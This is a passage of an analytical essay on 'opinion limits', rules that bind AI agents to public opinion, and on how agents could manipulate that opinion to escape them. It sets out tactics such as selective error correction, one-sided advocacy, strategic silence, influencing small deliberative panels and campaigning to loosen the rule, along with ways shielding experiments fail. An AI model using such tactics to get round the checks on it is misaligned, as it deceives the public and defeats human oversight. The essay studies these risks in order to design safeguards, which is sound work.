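The two views agree about the most worrying case, a misleading campaign, but for different reasons. If the limit is meant only to prevent harm, such a campaign matters because it reduces opposition without reducing harm, so lower opposition is no longer evidence that the practice is safe.

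But if only harm mattered, a regulator with good records of what customers paid would not need to ask the public anything. People may refuse to let a machine read their letters even when nobody loses money, and a veto is attractive partly because they can use it without proving an injury. The critic is right about honest persuasion, though, because a majority can freely accept a practice that ruins a minority, and nothing in the three steps prevents that. Baum suggests a hybrid in which a separate standard, such as total welfare, keeps a collective verdict from leading to seriously unethical results.

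### Politicians who shape the opinion that judges them

A more common objection is that nobody's opinions are free of influence, so it makes no sense to call some of them people's own. Baum accepts much of this, although he wrote his paper to warn about manipulation. He argues that people don't come with fixed moral views and need open debate to refine them, so he calls changing values through such debate "a feature, not a bug". Elections are a precedent, since politicians spend whole terms shaping the opinions of the voters who will judge them, and few people conclude that elections have no authority.

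*Politicians Don't Pander* (Jacobs and Shapiro, 2000) studies President Clinton's campaign for health care reform and Newt Gingrich's first Congress as Speaker of the House. It argues that American politicians use polls mainly to choose their words. A politician decides on a policy, tests which phrases and symbols appeal to the public, and repeats them until the policy seems to be what people wanted. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk" and say its purpose is to simulate responsiveness. An agent under an opinion limit could use surveys in the same way, to find the description of message reading that people mind least.

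Crafted talk often fails. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, as opponents and the press answered his message with their own. Jacobs and Shapiro found that crafted talk works better for opposing new proposals than for promoting them, because raising doubts is easier than settling them. Agents trying to get the public to accept message reading would therefore have the harder task, at least while critics can reach the same people. *Do politicians pander?* (2000), a reply to Jacobs and Shapiro's book, argues that the book's own case studies show public opinion constraining politicians more than Jacobs and Shapiro admit.

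The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found evidence of a kind of influence that takes less effort. A single poll can't show whether voters who agree with their candidate chose the candidate because of the policy or adopted the policy because the candidate held it. Lenz therefore used surveys of the same voters before and after campaigns in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. As the University of California, Berkeley reported in *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), voters who learned that their favourite candidate disagreed with them seldom switched candidates and instead changed their view of the policy. Lenz's earlier article, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), used the same kind of data to re-examine four cases in which a campaign seemed to have made an issue matter more to how people voted.

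Voters who adopt a candidate's position have usually heard the candidate's arguments too, so these surveys can't separate persuasion from deference. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, did so with the help of eight sitting legislators from one Midwestern state. The researchers first surveyed voters to find issues on which they did not share their legislator's position. The legislators then sent voters letters on official letterhead, with randomly assigned contents. About a week later, the researchers followed up with an apparently unrelated telephone survey.

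The first study involved one legislator and 1,146 voters. Voters who got a letter stating his position were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with it than those who got no letter. In the second study, seven legislators sent one of three letters.

| Letter | Change in the share who disagreed | Movement towards the legislator, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No position (the comparison group) | – | – |
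| Position with a line or two of justification | −7.1 points | 0.039 |
| Position with extended arguments | −3.5 points | 0.022 |

The long letter's effects were too small to distinguish from zero, as was the difference in how far the two letters moved people. Announcing a position therefore worked about as well as arguing for it. Voters who had disagreed with the position did not rate their legislator any lower after reading the letter. All eight legislators were Democrats, fewer than half of the voters completed the second interview, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the first weeks. The result differs from the chatbot experiments, in which persuasion grew with the number of factual claims, perhaps because a representative's letter works through trust.

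Deferring to a legislator can be a reasonable use of a voter's own judgement. Voters chose the legislator over a rival, may think the legislator knows more about pensions than they do, and can vote for someone else next time. Customers did not elect the agent that reads their messages, and no rival agent takes over if they turn against it. Elections show that a verdict can keep its authority even when the people it judges have influenced it, but not that every kind of influence is acceptable. Jacobs and Shapiro regard crafted talk as a threat to democracy.

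Jacobs and Shapiro allow leaders to defy public opinion occasionally, if they explain themselves openly and let the public judge afterwards. Their examples include Franklin Roosevelt's arming of merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War. Extending this exception to AI agents would defeat a limit based on public opinion, because that limit has to apply before the agents act.

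The political theorist Lisa Disch draws a more radical conclusion from this kind of evidence, that representatives help to create the preferences they answer to. Nearly everyone thinks representatives should respond to what their constituents want. According to her book *Making Constituencies*, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), this view presupposes that citizens settle their preferences before they have anything to do with politics. Her earlier article *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) proposed judging a system of representation by its "reflexivity", roughly how well it allows people to contest what representatives claim on their behalf. *Constituency Deliberation* goes further and holds that no evidence could distinguish legitimate education of constituents from illegitimate manipulation.

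That claim seems too strong for AI agents. If it were true of them, nobody could apply the second step of the argument. But an investigator who finds that an agent had instructions to hide its aim, or that it told customers something false, has evidence of manipulation without tracing where anyone's preferences came from. Disch's approach adds a useful question, which is whether critics had the same facts and could reach the same people. A fall in opposition deserves more weight if they did, and less if the agents were almost the only ones talking.

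### Accounts of manipulation

People care how they come to hold their preferences, as well as what those preferences are. Someone may be glad to learn to like opera from a friend but would resent acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these attitudes "preference-change preferences". The second step of the argument relies on them when it refers to means that people would reject. Theories of manipulation try to identify those means.

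The philosopher Robert Noggle, in a survey, sorts theories of manipulation into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, the second that it tricks someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and the third that it is pressure that falls short of coercion. A writing assistant that softens people's views through its suggested phrases might bypass their reason. Telling customers that fraud will soar unless agents read their messages is trickery if it isn't true. An agent that asks again each time a customer declines, and adds that other customers have been more helpful, is applying pressure.

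These theories assume that the manipulator has a human mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead look for four features that one might measure in a machine.

The first mark, an incentive to influence people, is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can copy manipulative behavior from its training text without gaining anything by it, and a system that has an incentive need not act on it.

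Intent is harder to define without claiming that the system has a mind. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They report a more detailed proposal by Hal Ashton, which sets four conditions: other actions were available, the system can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. An agent would meet all four if it could have described message reading plainly, chose vaguer words because it expected fewer complaints, saw complaints drop, and was blocked less often. Checking whether a system foresaw the result requires knowing what it predicts, which is often hidden inside the model.

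The soothing agent that a developer keeps because it gets more work done might not meet these conditions. Carroll and colleagues also mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. That would at least cover a developer who noticed that one version met less opposition and released it without asking why.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from persuasion, since people can't consent to or resist influence they don't notice. It is hard to measure because asking people whether an AI influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Openness also doesn't always rule out manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that people can know someone is manipulating them, as with a guilt trip.

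The last mark of manipulation is harm, usually meaning that the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. Applying this test requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were beforehand is not enough, because a good news service changes people too. Some manipulation may also be beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting people's inertia, although critics reply that bypassing someone's judgement is itself a harm.

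An opinion limit raises a further difficulty because the people the agents mislead may not be the ones harmed. Someone who never shops with the firm can hear a misleading account of message reading, answer in the survey that it sounds fine, and lose nothing. The harm falls on customers who pay more once the limit lapses. The whole campaign would therefore pass a test that counted only harm to the people misled.

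Timing causes a similar problem. The 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act dealt with techniques that distort people's behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman argued that it should also cover preferences, because a system can change them now and affect what people do much later. A campaign that makes people comfortable with message reading in March might not change anyone's behaviour until the survey in January.

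Jacobs and Shapiro use a simpler definition from the political scientist John Zaller, which fits an opinion limit better than any of the four marks alone. Manipulating people means leading them to opinions they would not hold if they had the best available information and analysis. In the terms used earlier, manipulation moves held opposition away from considered opposition. This definition can be applied without knowing an agent's intentions, and it covers agents that no one designed to manipulate. Its weakness is that it permits lying in a good cause. If people would accept a practice once they fully understood it, an agent could persuade them to accept it with an invented reason, and this would not count as manipulation.

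### Getting used to it

People can also stop objecting without any message from the agents. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences adaptive when people come to want less of what they cannot have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. The standard example in ethics is people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less.

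Suppose agents at every large retailer start reading customers' messages during a gap in enforcement. Customers object at first, but complaining changes nothing and every shop does the same, so some gradually stop minding. Opposition falls from 58% to 45%. Nobody has lied, and the agents may not have intended the effect. But it would be odd to treat the fall as approval, because it comes from the spread of the practice that the limit was supposed to control.

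Elster contrasted adaptation with changes of this sort that he did not find suspect, such as deliberate character planning, as when someone sets out to become content with a simple life, and learning from experience. A person who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will usually still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the missing option returns.

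The retailers could test for this difference by offering a random group of customers a shop where no agent reads their messages, at the same average prices, and requiring them to choose, so that nobody stays with the agents out of inertia. If most of those who had stopped objecting choose the shop without message reading, they had resigned themselves to the practice. If they stay with the agents, they have probably learned that it suits them, and their acceptance should count.

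### Overruling people who now consent

Suppose a campaign by AI agents misled people, and a majority now sincerely accepts message reading. A regulator who keeps the ban on message reading disregards their consent, which looks like paternalism.

One reply is that the ban restricts agents and not people. If the limit allows exceptions, a customer who wants personal prices could still give individual permission, and would lose only the power to consent on everyone else's behalf. That is a good answer where exceptions are practical, but sometimes they aren't, because a message has two parties and only one may have agreed.

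The regulator could also tell people what the agents had done, supply the facts the campaign left out, and survey them again. This treats people as competent judges who lacked information. If most of them still accept the practice, the regulator has no good reason to keep overruling them, and the limit should lapse. Paternalism is therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent override than to a delay for a second survey.

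A second survey can't correct for every kind of influence. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, sincerely approves of what he now sees and would probably approve of how he came to see it. If agents have changed people's values that thoroughly, asking them again only records the change. The regulator would learn more from people who had not talked to the agents, or from what people said about such methods before the campaign began.

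Appealing to what people would think under better conditions is not neutral either. Philosophers usually describe those conditions as full information, calm reflection and enough time. Franklin and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that choosing these conditions is itself a preference about preferences. Some people feel that their truest views emerge in emotional moments, and a regulator who discounts those views is siding against them.

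### Three tests and a regress

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's aggregate values to the actor's advantage, so he needs a way to tell good manipulation from bad. He offers three tests, and each can count for or against an action.

| Test | Baum's illustration | A misleading campaign about message reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the existing process of collective choice support or oppose the action? | Killing opponents is bad wherever a society has outlawed killing through such a process | Bad only if a law or the limit itself already forbids such campaigns |
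| Does it improve or worsen who counts, how the process measures their values, or how it combines them? | The campaign for women's suffrage was good because it gave standing to people who should have had it | Depends on whether the survey is supposed to measure present or considered opinion |
| Is it good or bad by an ethical theory that does not depend on collective choice? | Killing opponents is bad on many such theories | Bad on any theory that condemns deceiving people for profit |

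The tests can give different results. If only living adults count, killing opponents is neutral by the second test, since the dead no longer have standing. In an authoritarian country whose laws did not come from collective choice, it would also pass the first test, and would be wrong only according to an independent ethical theory. The misleading campaign is a milder case of the same problem. It doesn't change the sample, the question or the threshold, so a designer who set out to measure present opinion has no reason to object to the measurement.

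Baum concludes that the standard for judging manipulation cannot come from aggregate opinion, because the standard itself affects that opinion. This is a problem for the three-step argument, which relies on the claim that people would reject the means used. Agents could first persuade the public that an assistant should be free to defend its owner's practices by any means. Once people no longer rejected those means, the agents could use them to win acceptance for message reading, and the argument would give no grounds for objecting to either campaign.

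One way to limit the regress is to rely on people's views of such methods in cases where AI agents have no stake. Most people would object to a landlord lying to tenants before they voted on a rent rule, and people held that view long before AI agents existed. People may not have settled views about new methods, such as slanted autocomplete suggestions. The designers of the limit would then have to defend a rule on its merits, as they already must when they decide whose views count.

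### The defendant and the jury

Courts have dealt for centuries with people who have a strong interest in changing the minds of those who judge them. A defendant may plead, call witnesses and hire the most persuasive lawyer available, but may not choose the jury or instruct it. In American courts the defence can question potential jurors and reject some, but so can the prosecution, and a judge supervises both. Each side can suggest wording for the jury's instructions, but the judge gives them.

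On this comparison, agents and their owners may argue that message reading is harmless, but they should not pick the survey's respondents or write its questions. Courts also forbid either side to talk to jurors in private, because the other side could not hear what was said and answer it. This rule matters even more for AI. An agent that explains its own pricing to one customer at a time is doing roughly what a defendant would do by talking to each juror alone.

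The comparison with a jury has limits. Jurors hear a case for a few days, whereas the public deals with the agents all year, and customers need answers to their questions. A jury also applies a law that others made, while the public is deciding what the rule should be. Courts protect defendants so carefully because the state may imprison them, and a firm that stands to lose a profitable practice has a weaker claim to the same protections.

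### Five hard cases

Agents can mislead the public by choosing which errors to correct, even if each correction is honest. Suppose 10% of adults oppose message reading only because they wrongly believe that the agents forward messages to employers. Once the agents correct this error, opposition falls from 58% to 48% and the limit lapses. The correction is true and made openly, and it brings people closer to their considered view. But suppose another 10% of adults accept the practice only because they wrongly believe that the firm deletes every message within a day. Correcting both errors would leave opposition at 58%, and the agents have a reason to correct only the first. A regulator therefore has to judge the agents' general practice of correcting errors.

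The same is true of an agent that states only true but favourable facts. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* quotes a definition of rational persuasion by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. The persuader changes someone's attitude only by providing reasons, the other person adopts the attitude because of some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. One-sided but true advocacy fits the definition, and lawyers practise it. It works in court because the other side presents what the first left out. One-sided argument is therefore legitimate where critics have access to the missing facts, but much harder to defend where only the firm knows them. For example, only the firm may know how many customers pay more.

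Giving people benefits until they stop objecting can be bribery or a real improvement. If the firm shares its gains by giving a discount to everyone whose messages the agents read, people are judging a better practice than before, and the limit has worked. If it sends every adult a voucher in the month before the survey, it is paying for approval, because the voucher has nothing to do with how the agents set prices. Benefits can also divide the public. If 60% of adults save money at the expense of the other 40%, opposition might settle at 40% without any manipulation. Showing that people's opinions are their own would not answer the objection that this result is unfair to the minority.

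An agent that persuades openly with superhuman skill would pass most of the tests for manipulation, since it hides nothing and gives real reasons. The trouble is that its success might not depend on whether it is right. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that message reading is or isn't acceptable on full consideration. An ordinary advocate wins the public over 90% of the time if the practice is acceptable and 30% of the time if it isn't. When the public comes round, the probability that the practice is acceptable rises to

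0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If an advocate is so skilled that it wins 90% of the time whether or not it is right, a win leaves the probability that it is right at 50%. People have changed their minds, but the change is no longer evidence about the agents' conduct. The experiments in which AI argued for conspiracy theories as effectively as against them suggest that this could happen.

McKenna doubts that AI will become much more persuasive than people are, and he sees nothing irrational in accepting a good argument from a machine. He worries that a few companies could produce so many arguments, so cheaply, that they dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". People would be exposed to this because they rely on one another for most of the arguments they consider. On this view, a skilled AI advocate for message reading is tolerable if its critics have comparable tools. People might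 accept the influence of one good argument and still reject a debate in which the agents' owners supplied nearly all the arguments.

Silence is the most awkward case, because an agent influences opinion whether or not it mentions message reading. It is more useful to ask whether the agent's silence depends on the effect it expects than to ask what would have happened if it had done nothing, since doing nothing is the conduct in question. An assistant that never brings up anyone's pricing methods, but answers fully when a customer asks, is following a rule that will sometimes reduce support for its owner. An assistant that volunteers information about the fraud it has prevented, but discusses prices only when asked, is using silence to shape public opinion. Even consistent silence can leave most of the public unaware of message reading, so it is acceptable in an agent only if the firm itself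 discloses the practice.

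## Ways to make an opinion limit harder to influence

Designers can try to protect an opinion limit by changing whose opinion counts, what the agents gain by influencing it, how a survey measures it, or what the rule does with the result. Researchers have published formal methods for the first two, but these address AI agents in general, and nobody seems to have tested them on an opinion limit. The proposed changes to the survey and the rule are mostly sketches adapted from experiments, courts and constitutions.

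### Changing whose opinion counts

The simplest remedy is to freeze opinion at a starting date. If the first survey finds 58% opposition to reading private messages, the ban stays whatever people say later, so the agents gain nothing by campaigning. But freezing also preserves every mistake people had made by that date. A survey taken before anyone knew of message reading would find only 30% opposition, and the practice would then be allowed permanently. A firm could therefore secure lasting permission for a practice by getting it into the survey early.

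Carroll and colleagues found a similar fault in AI systems that serve a person's initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, its best course is to convert him again. Retraining the system on his later views may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories. A frozen limit would also ignore people's new views, though it would not push them back to their old ones.

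The counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues lets opinion develop but uses the opinion people would have had without the agent's influence. They explain it with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its instructions. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write its own goal. Under the counterfactual method, it must pursue what the envelope would have contained by then if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

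In the notation used earlier, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define the fixed rule

*q*(*r* | *e*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *e*, π₀) · P(*r* | *h*).

For each possible environment *e*, the rule computes which histories the default policy would have produced and what the learning process would have output given them. The agent's real actions do not appear in *q*, so the process is uninfluenceable.

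Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on the grid where an agent can ask either parent about a career. Under their default policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so the scores below treat her answer as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
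| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| They agree; either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every row, but its designers decided what counted as doing well. If their default policy had been to ask the father, the correct career in the first row would have been doctor. The agent can't choose the answer because the designers decide in advance how to find it.

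An opinion limit would need a definition of "without the agents' influence". If it means the agents never existed, nobody would have heard of their message reading, and opposition would be 30%. A better default might be agents that describe the practice plainly when asked and never raise it themselves. Someone must also estimate what public opinion would be under the chosen default. Armstrong's team could calculate it because they had built the grid, but a regulator would need evidence from real people the agents had not influenced.

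Designers could instead use what people would want if they were better informed. The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. As Baum describes it, an AI system observes people's existing values and works out what they would value if they were as smart as the system. It could defer to an ordinary vote, but only "when people are grown enough to handle it". An agent would gain nothing by misleading the public if the extrapolation removed the effects of the deception.

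The result then depends on who does the extrapolating. One analyst might assume that a better-informed public would know how many customers pay more, and predict 65% opposition. Another might assume that it would also know how much fraud the agents catch, and predict 45%. A survey can't settle this, because the better-informed public is hypothetical. If an AI system makes the prediction, it may be judging its own conduct.

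Considered opposition is a more modest standard because it adds only the relevant facts and time to weigh them. Researchers can partly test it by informing real people and asking them again. Konya and colleagues also let people do the reflecting themselves.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose evaluation an AI system should serve when it can change the evaluator. They wrote about individuals but think their model could easily be adapted to the combined preferences of a group.

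| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that ends in approval is rewarded |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the system | Rules out help in improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
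| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as preferences develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards tricks that work at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A single one chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one that the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

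An ordinary opinion limit resembles real-time reward because it follows what people think now. Freezing opinion corresponds to initial reward, the counterfactual method to natural shifts reward, and extrapolated volition to privileged reward. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is close to final reward, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Fixing whose evaluation counts does not always prevent unwanted influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition encourages him until he succeeds, and he then dislikes being a poet. His preferences changed once he had the life he wanted, without the assistant needing to change them. A limit based on last year's opinion could similarly permit an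 act that people come to hate once they live with it.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which rejects any policy that some reachable version of the person would rate below doing nothing. From the remaining policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. For message reading, the equivalent rule would permit the practice only if the public would prefer it both before and after any campaign. That would defeat the agents' campaigns, but it would also ban every harmless practice that an alarming rumour could turn people against.

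All eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use. But the examples are deliberately simple and show only that each notion can fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count when people change their minds. A regulator might likewise do better to use several imperfect safeguards than to search for a single correct definition of the public's view.

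### Changing what the agents gain

A designer can also leave the limit alone and remove the agent's reason to influence opinion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to do harm by interfering with it deliberately. They give political beliefs as an example. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part:

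score(*a*) = U(*a*, Z(*ā*)).

Here *a* is the action being evaluated, *ā* is a default action, Z(*ā*) is the state the delicate part would have been in after *ā*, and U is the agent's ordinary utility.

In a demonstration of a path-specific objective, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route scores 1 and the short route scores 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push that person into a river, and an ordinary agent does. Under the path-specific objective, each action gets the score it would have had if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route.

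With the earlier payoffs, the method scores a campaign for message reading as though opposition were still 58%. Message reading would still count as blocked, so the campaign would score −3 instead of 7, and the agent would choose the substitute worth 4. The method removes the effect of opinion on the verdict only in the score used to train the agent, and the real limit still follows public opinion.

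An agent trained this way will still take advantage of a change it did not aim for. When Farquhar and colleagues made their agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. An agent whose soothing manner happened to lower opposition would likewise use the permission this gave it.

They also ran Krueger's simulated news recommender, using the corrected score to decide which versions the outer loop copied. The recommender stayed about as accurate as under ordinary selection, and readers' interests drifted more slowly, but they still drifted. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may meet this condition because many different sources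 influence people. This is less plausible if most of that influence comes from a few similar AI models.

The method also requires an estimate of what opinion would have been otherwise, and experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, an agent scored at a constant level of public opposition might still earn a bonus for receiving few complaints, and could then learn the same soothing behaviour as before.

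Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose a budget for it. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance, at time *t*, between people's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. The system must satisfy

Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ B and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*,

where B is the total budget and δ is the largest permitted gap.

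For an opinion limit, a regulator could measure the gap between opposition and its baseline each month, in points. With B = 12 and δ = 2, the agents could hold opposition one point below the baseline for a year, or two points below it for six months. A nine-point fall would immediately break the second condition because the gap would exceed δ. Kanwal and Tran intend that condition to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline.

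The budget has several gaps of its own:

- It counts an honest correction and a lie alike. Kanwal and Tran add a condition that the system must not be expected to increase people's factual errors, but an agent that corrected only the errors that hurt its owner would pass.
- It compares averages, so agents could push two groups in opposite directions and register no influence.
- It covers one system at a time. Nine firms whose agents each lowered opposition by one point could together bring 58% down to 49%.

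A regulator could close the last gap by making all the firms share one budget, though it would then have to divide that budget among them. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open because the right one depends on the setting. In education, it might be a human tutor. They offer the framework as a sketch and report no experiments.

Developers already give their models written rules about influence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to change beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also says that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in how Claude informs or advises people, except where Claude's own conduct could harm the company. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective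 emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.

These passages would cover a model that argued for looser rules on its own conduct, though they are not specific to opinion about AI. They offer less protection when a business asks for the argument, because both documents allow some one-sided persuasive writing on request. Written rules can also fail in training, as when El and Zou's models made more false statements despite instructions to stay truthful. Because the companies can rewrite the documents, a regulator could not treat them as a fixed part of an opinion limit.

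### Changing the measurement

Whoever writes the survey should have no stake in the result. Baum lists loaded questions among the ways designers can bias a collective decision. An independent office could choose the wording before firms see it, publish every version it tests, and pick acts for the survey at random from the agents' records. That would prevent a firm from choosing the most favourable of 20 designs or keeping an act off the questionnaire. Rules requiring reports of what the agents ordinarily do would supply the records. The office would become the obvious target for pressure, so no single official should be able to change a question.

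A deliberative panel is a better way to measure considered opposition. A random sample of adults studies and discusses the practice before voting, which can undo the effects of a misleading campaign or low awareness if the panel learns what the firm left out. Someone must still choose the briefing material, and the agents should have no part in writing it or running the discussion.

Panels are expensive and therefore small. If 58% of a 200-member panel opposed message reading, the margin of error would be nearly seven points either way. A small panel is also easier to influence. To bring opposition down to 50%, the agents would have to win over eight million people in a country of 100 million adults, but only 16 on the panel. The office should keep members' names secret and limit their contact with the agents until the panel has finished. Even then, agents may have shaped members' opinions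 for years before they joined.

To find out how much the agents have influenced opinion, a regulator could compare people they have reached with people they have not. It might recruit 2,000 adults and assign half of them at random to a shielded group. For several months, agents would not discuss their own conduct with these people or select news about it for them. Both groups would then answer the same survey. If 58% of the shielded group and 49% of the exposed group opposed message reading, the 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, would be

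(58 − 49) ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 9 ± 4.4,

or from about 4.6 to 13.4 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Some of the nine-point difference may reflect accurate information that the shielded group missed, so the comparison does not show that the agents manipulated anyone. A regulator could keep the ban based on the 58% while it examined what the agents had told the exposed group. The comparison would also provide the estimate of uninfluenced opinion that the counterfactual method and path-specific objectives require.

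Small effects require much larger groups, with roughly 17,000 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 1.5 points. A more serious problem is that the shielded group lives among everyone else. Its members talk to exposed friends, read articles that journalists researched with AI, and hear politicians who have read AI-assisted letters from constituents. The next table assumes that the agents lower opposition by nine points among those they reach directly, and that some of this effect spreads.

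| Share of the effect that reaches the shielded group | Shielded | Exposed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 49% | 9 points |
| Half | 53.5% | 49% | 4.5 points |
| All | 49% | 49% | 0 |

In the last row, the agents caused the entire fall, but the comparison shows no effect. A regulator might lift the ban, believing the public had changed its mind on its own. Shielding therefore becomes less reliable as agents spread.

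Shielding whole towns would reduce the leakage, because most of a person's neighbours would be shielded too, though national news and politics would still reach those towns. But people in the same town tend to think alike, so each additional person interviewed there adds less information. With 20 towns in each group, 50 people interviewed per town and a modest correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the interval around the nine-point difference would widen to 0.9–17.1 points. A regulator could keep records from before the agents arrived, but these would go out of date, just as a frozen survey would.

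### Changing the rule

An opinion limit can make a ban easier to impose than to lift. It could forbid an act as soon as one survey finds more than 50% opposed, but lift the ban only after three surveys in a row, held six months apart on unannounced dates, find 50% or less opposed.

Lifting a ban only after three surveys in a row find opposition at 50% or less would make short campaigns much less useful. Most of the AI's effect in the expert study had faded within about ten months, so the agents would have to keep renewing it. Fewer bans would also lapse by chance. If true opposition is 52%, a survey of 1,000 people has about a one in ten chance of finding 50% or less. If one such result were enough to lift the ban, the chance of it lapsing at least once in ten surveys would be roughly two in three. The chance that three surveys in a row would all find 50% or less is about one in a thousand.

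The rule's drawback is that it also blocks acts that people oppose by mistake. A rival could spread a false story just before a survey and bring about a ban that lasts at least 18 months. That may be acceptable for message reading, because a mistaken ban would deprive customers of some discounts, whereas a firm given permission by mistake could not unread their messages. But if the ban applied to an agent that spots medical emergencies, people could die. The rule should therefore relax more slowly for acts that are hard to undo. It also needs a quick way to lift a ban when a panel finds that the opposition came from a false story.

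Relaxing the limit slowly does not stop agents that can sustain their influence on opinion for years. Designers could implement the separate ethical standard in Baum's hybrid as a short list of acts that stay forbidden regardless of public support. Some prohibitions would protect the limit itself by forbidding agents to answer the survey, pose as members of the public, falsify records or seek out panel members. Without these, agents could rig one survey to get permission to rig later ones. Other prohibitions would protect minorities, for example from practices that could ruin them even if most people benefited.

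If some prohibitions hold regardless of public opinion, agents can't weaken them by changing people's minds, but the public can't lift them either. The list of these prohibitions should therefore be short, and opinion should still decide the rest, including whether agents may read messages to set prices.

### Who may amend the limit

Somebody has to be able to correct the list, the threshold and the survey rules. If an ordinary majority could change them, the agents would campaign for an amendment instead of defending particular acts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would let the agents read people's messages even if 58% of adults still opposed it, and would also permit every other act that between 50% and 60% oppose. People might also object less to a technical change in a threshold than to agents reading their messages.

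Amending the limit should be harder than lifting a single ban. In Sweden, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Amending an opinion limit could likewise require two votes in the legislature, with an election and a new deliberative panel between them. Developers could argue for an amendment in public and would have to disclose any use of AI to promote it, but they could not draft the question or select the panel.

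This arrangement would still leave the decision with voters and lawmakers whom agents can influence. Letting the original designers decide would avoid that, but it would give them permanent power over everyone else and preserve their mistakes. Either way, the designers have to impose some values at the start, a difficulty Baum cites as the "democratic imposition problem". A fixed review date would at least require each generation to reconsider those values. The review should come early, while people who remember life without the agents can still take part.
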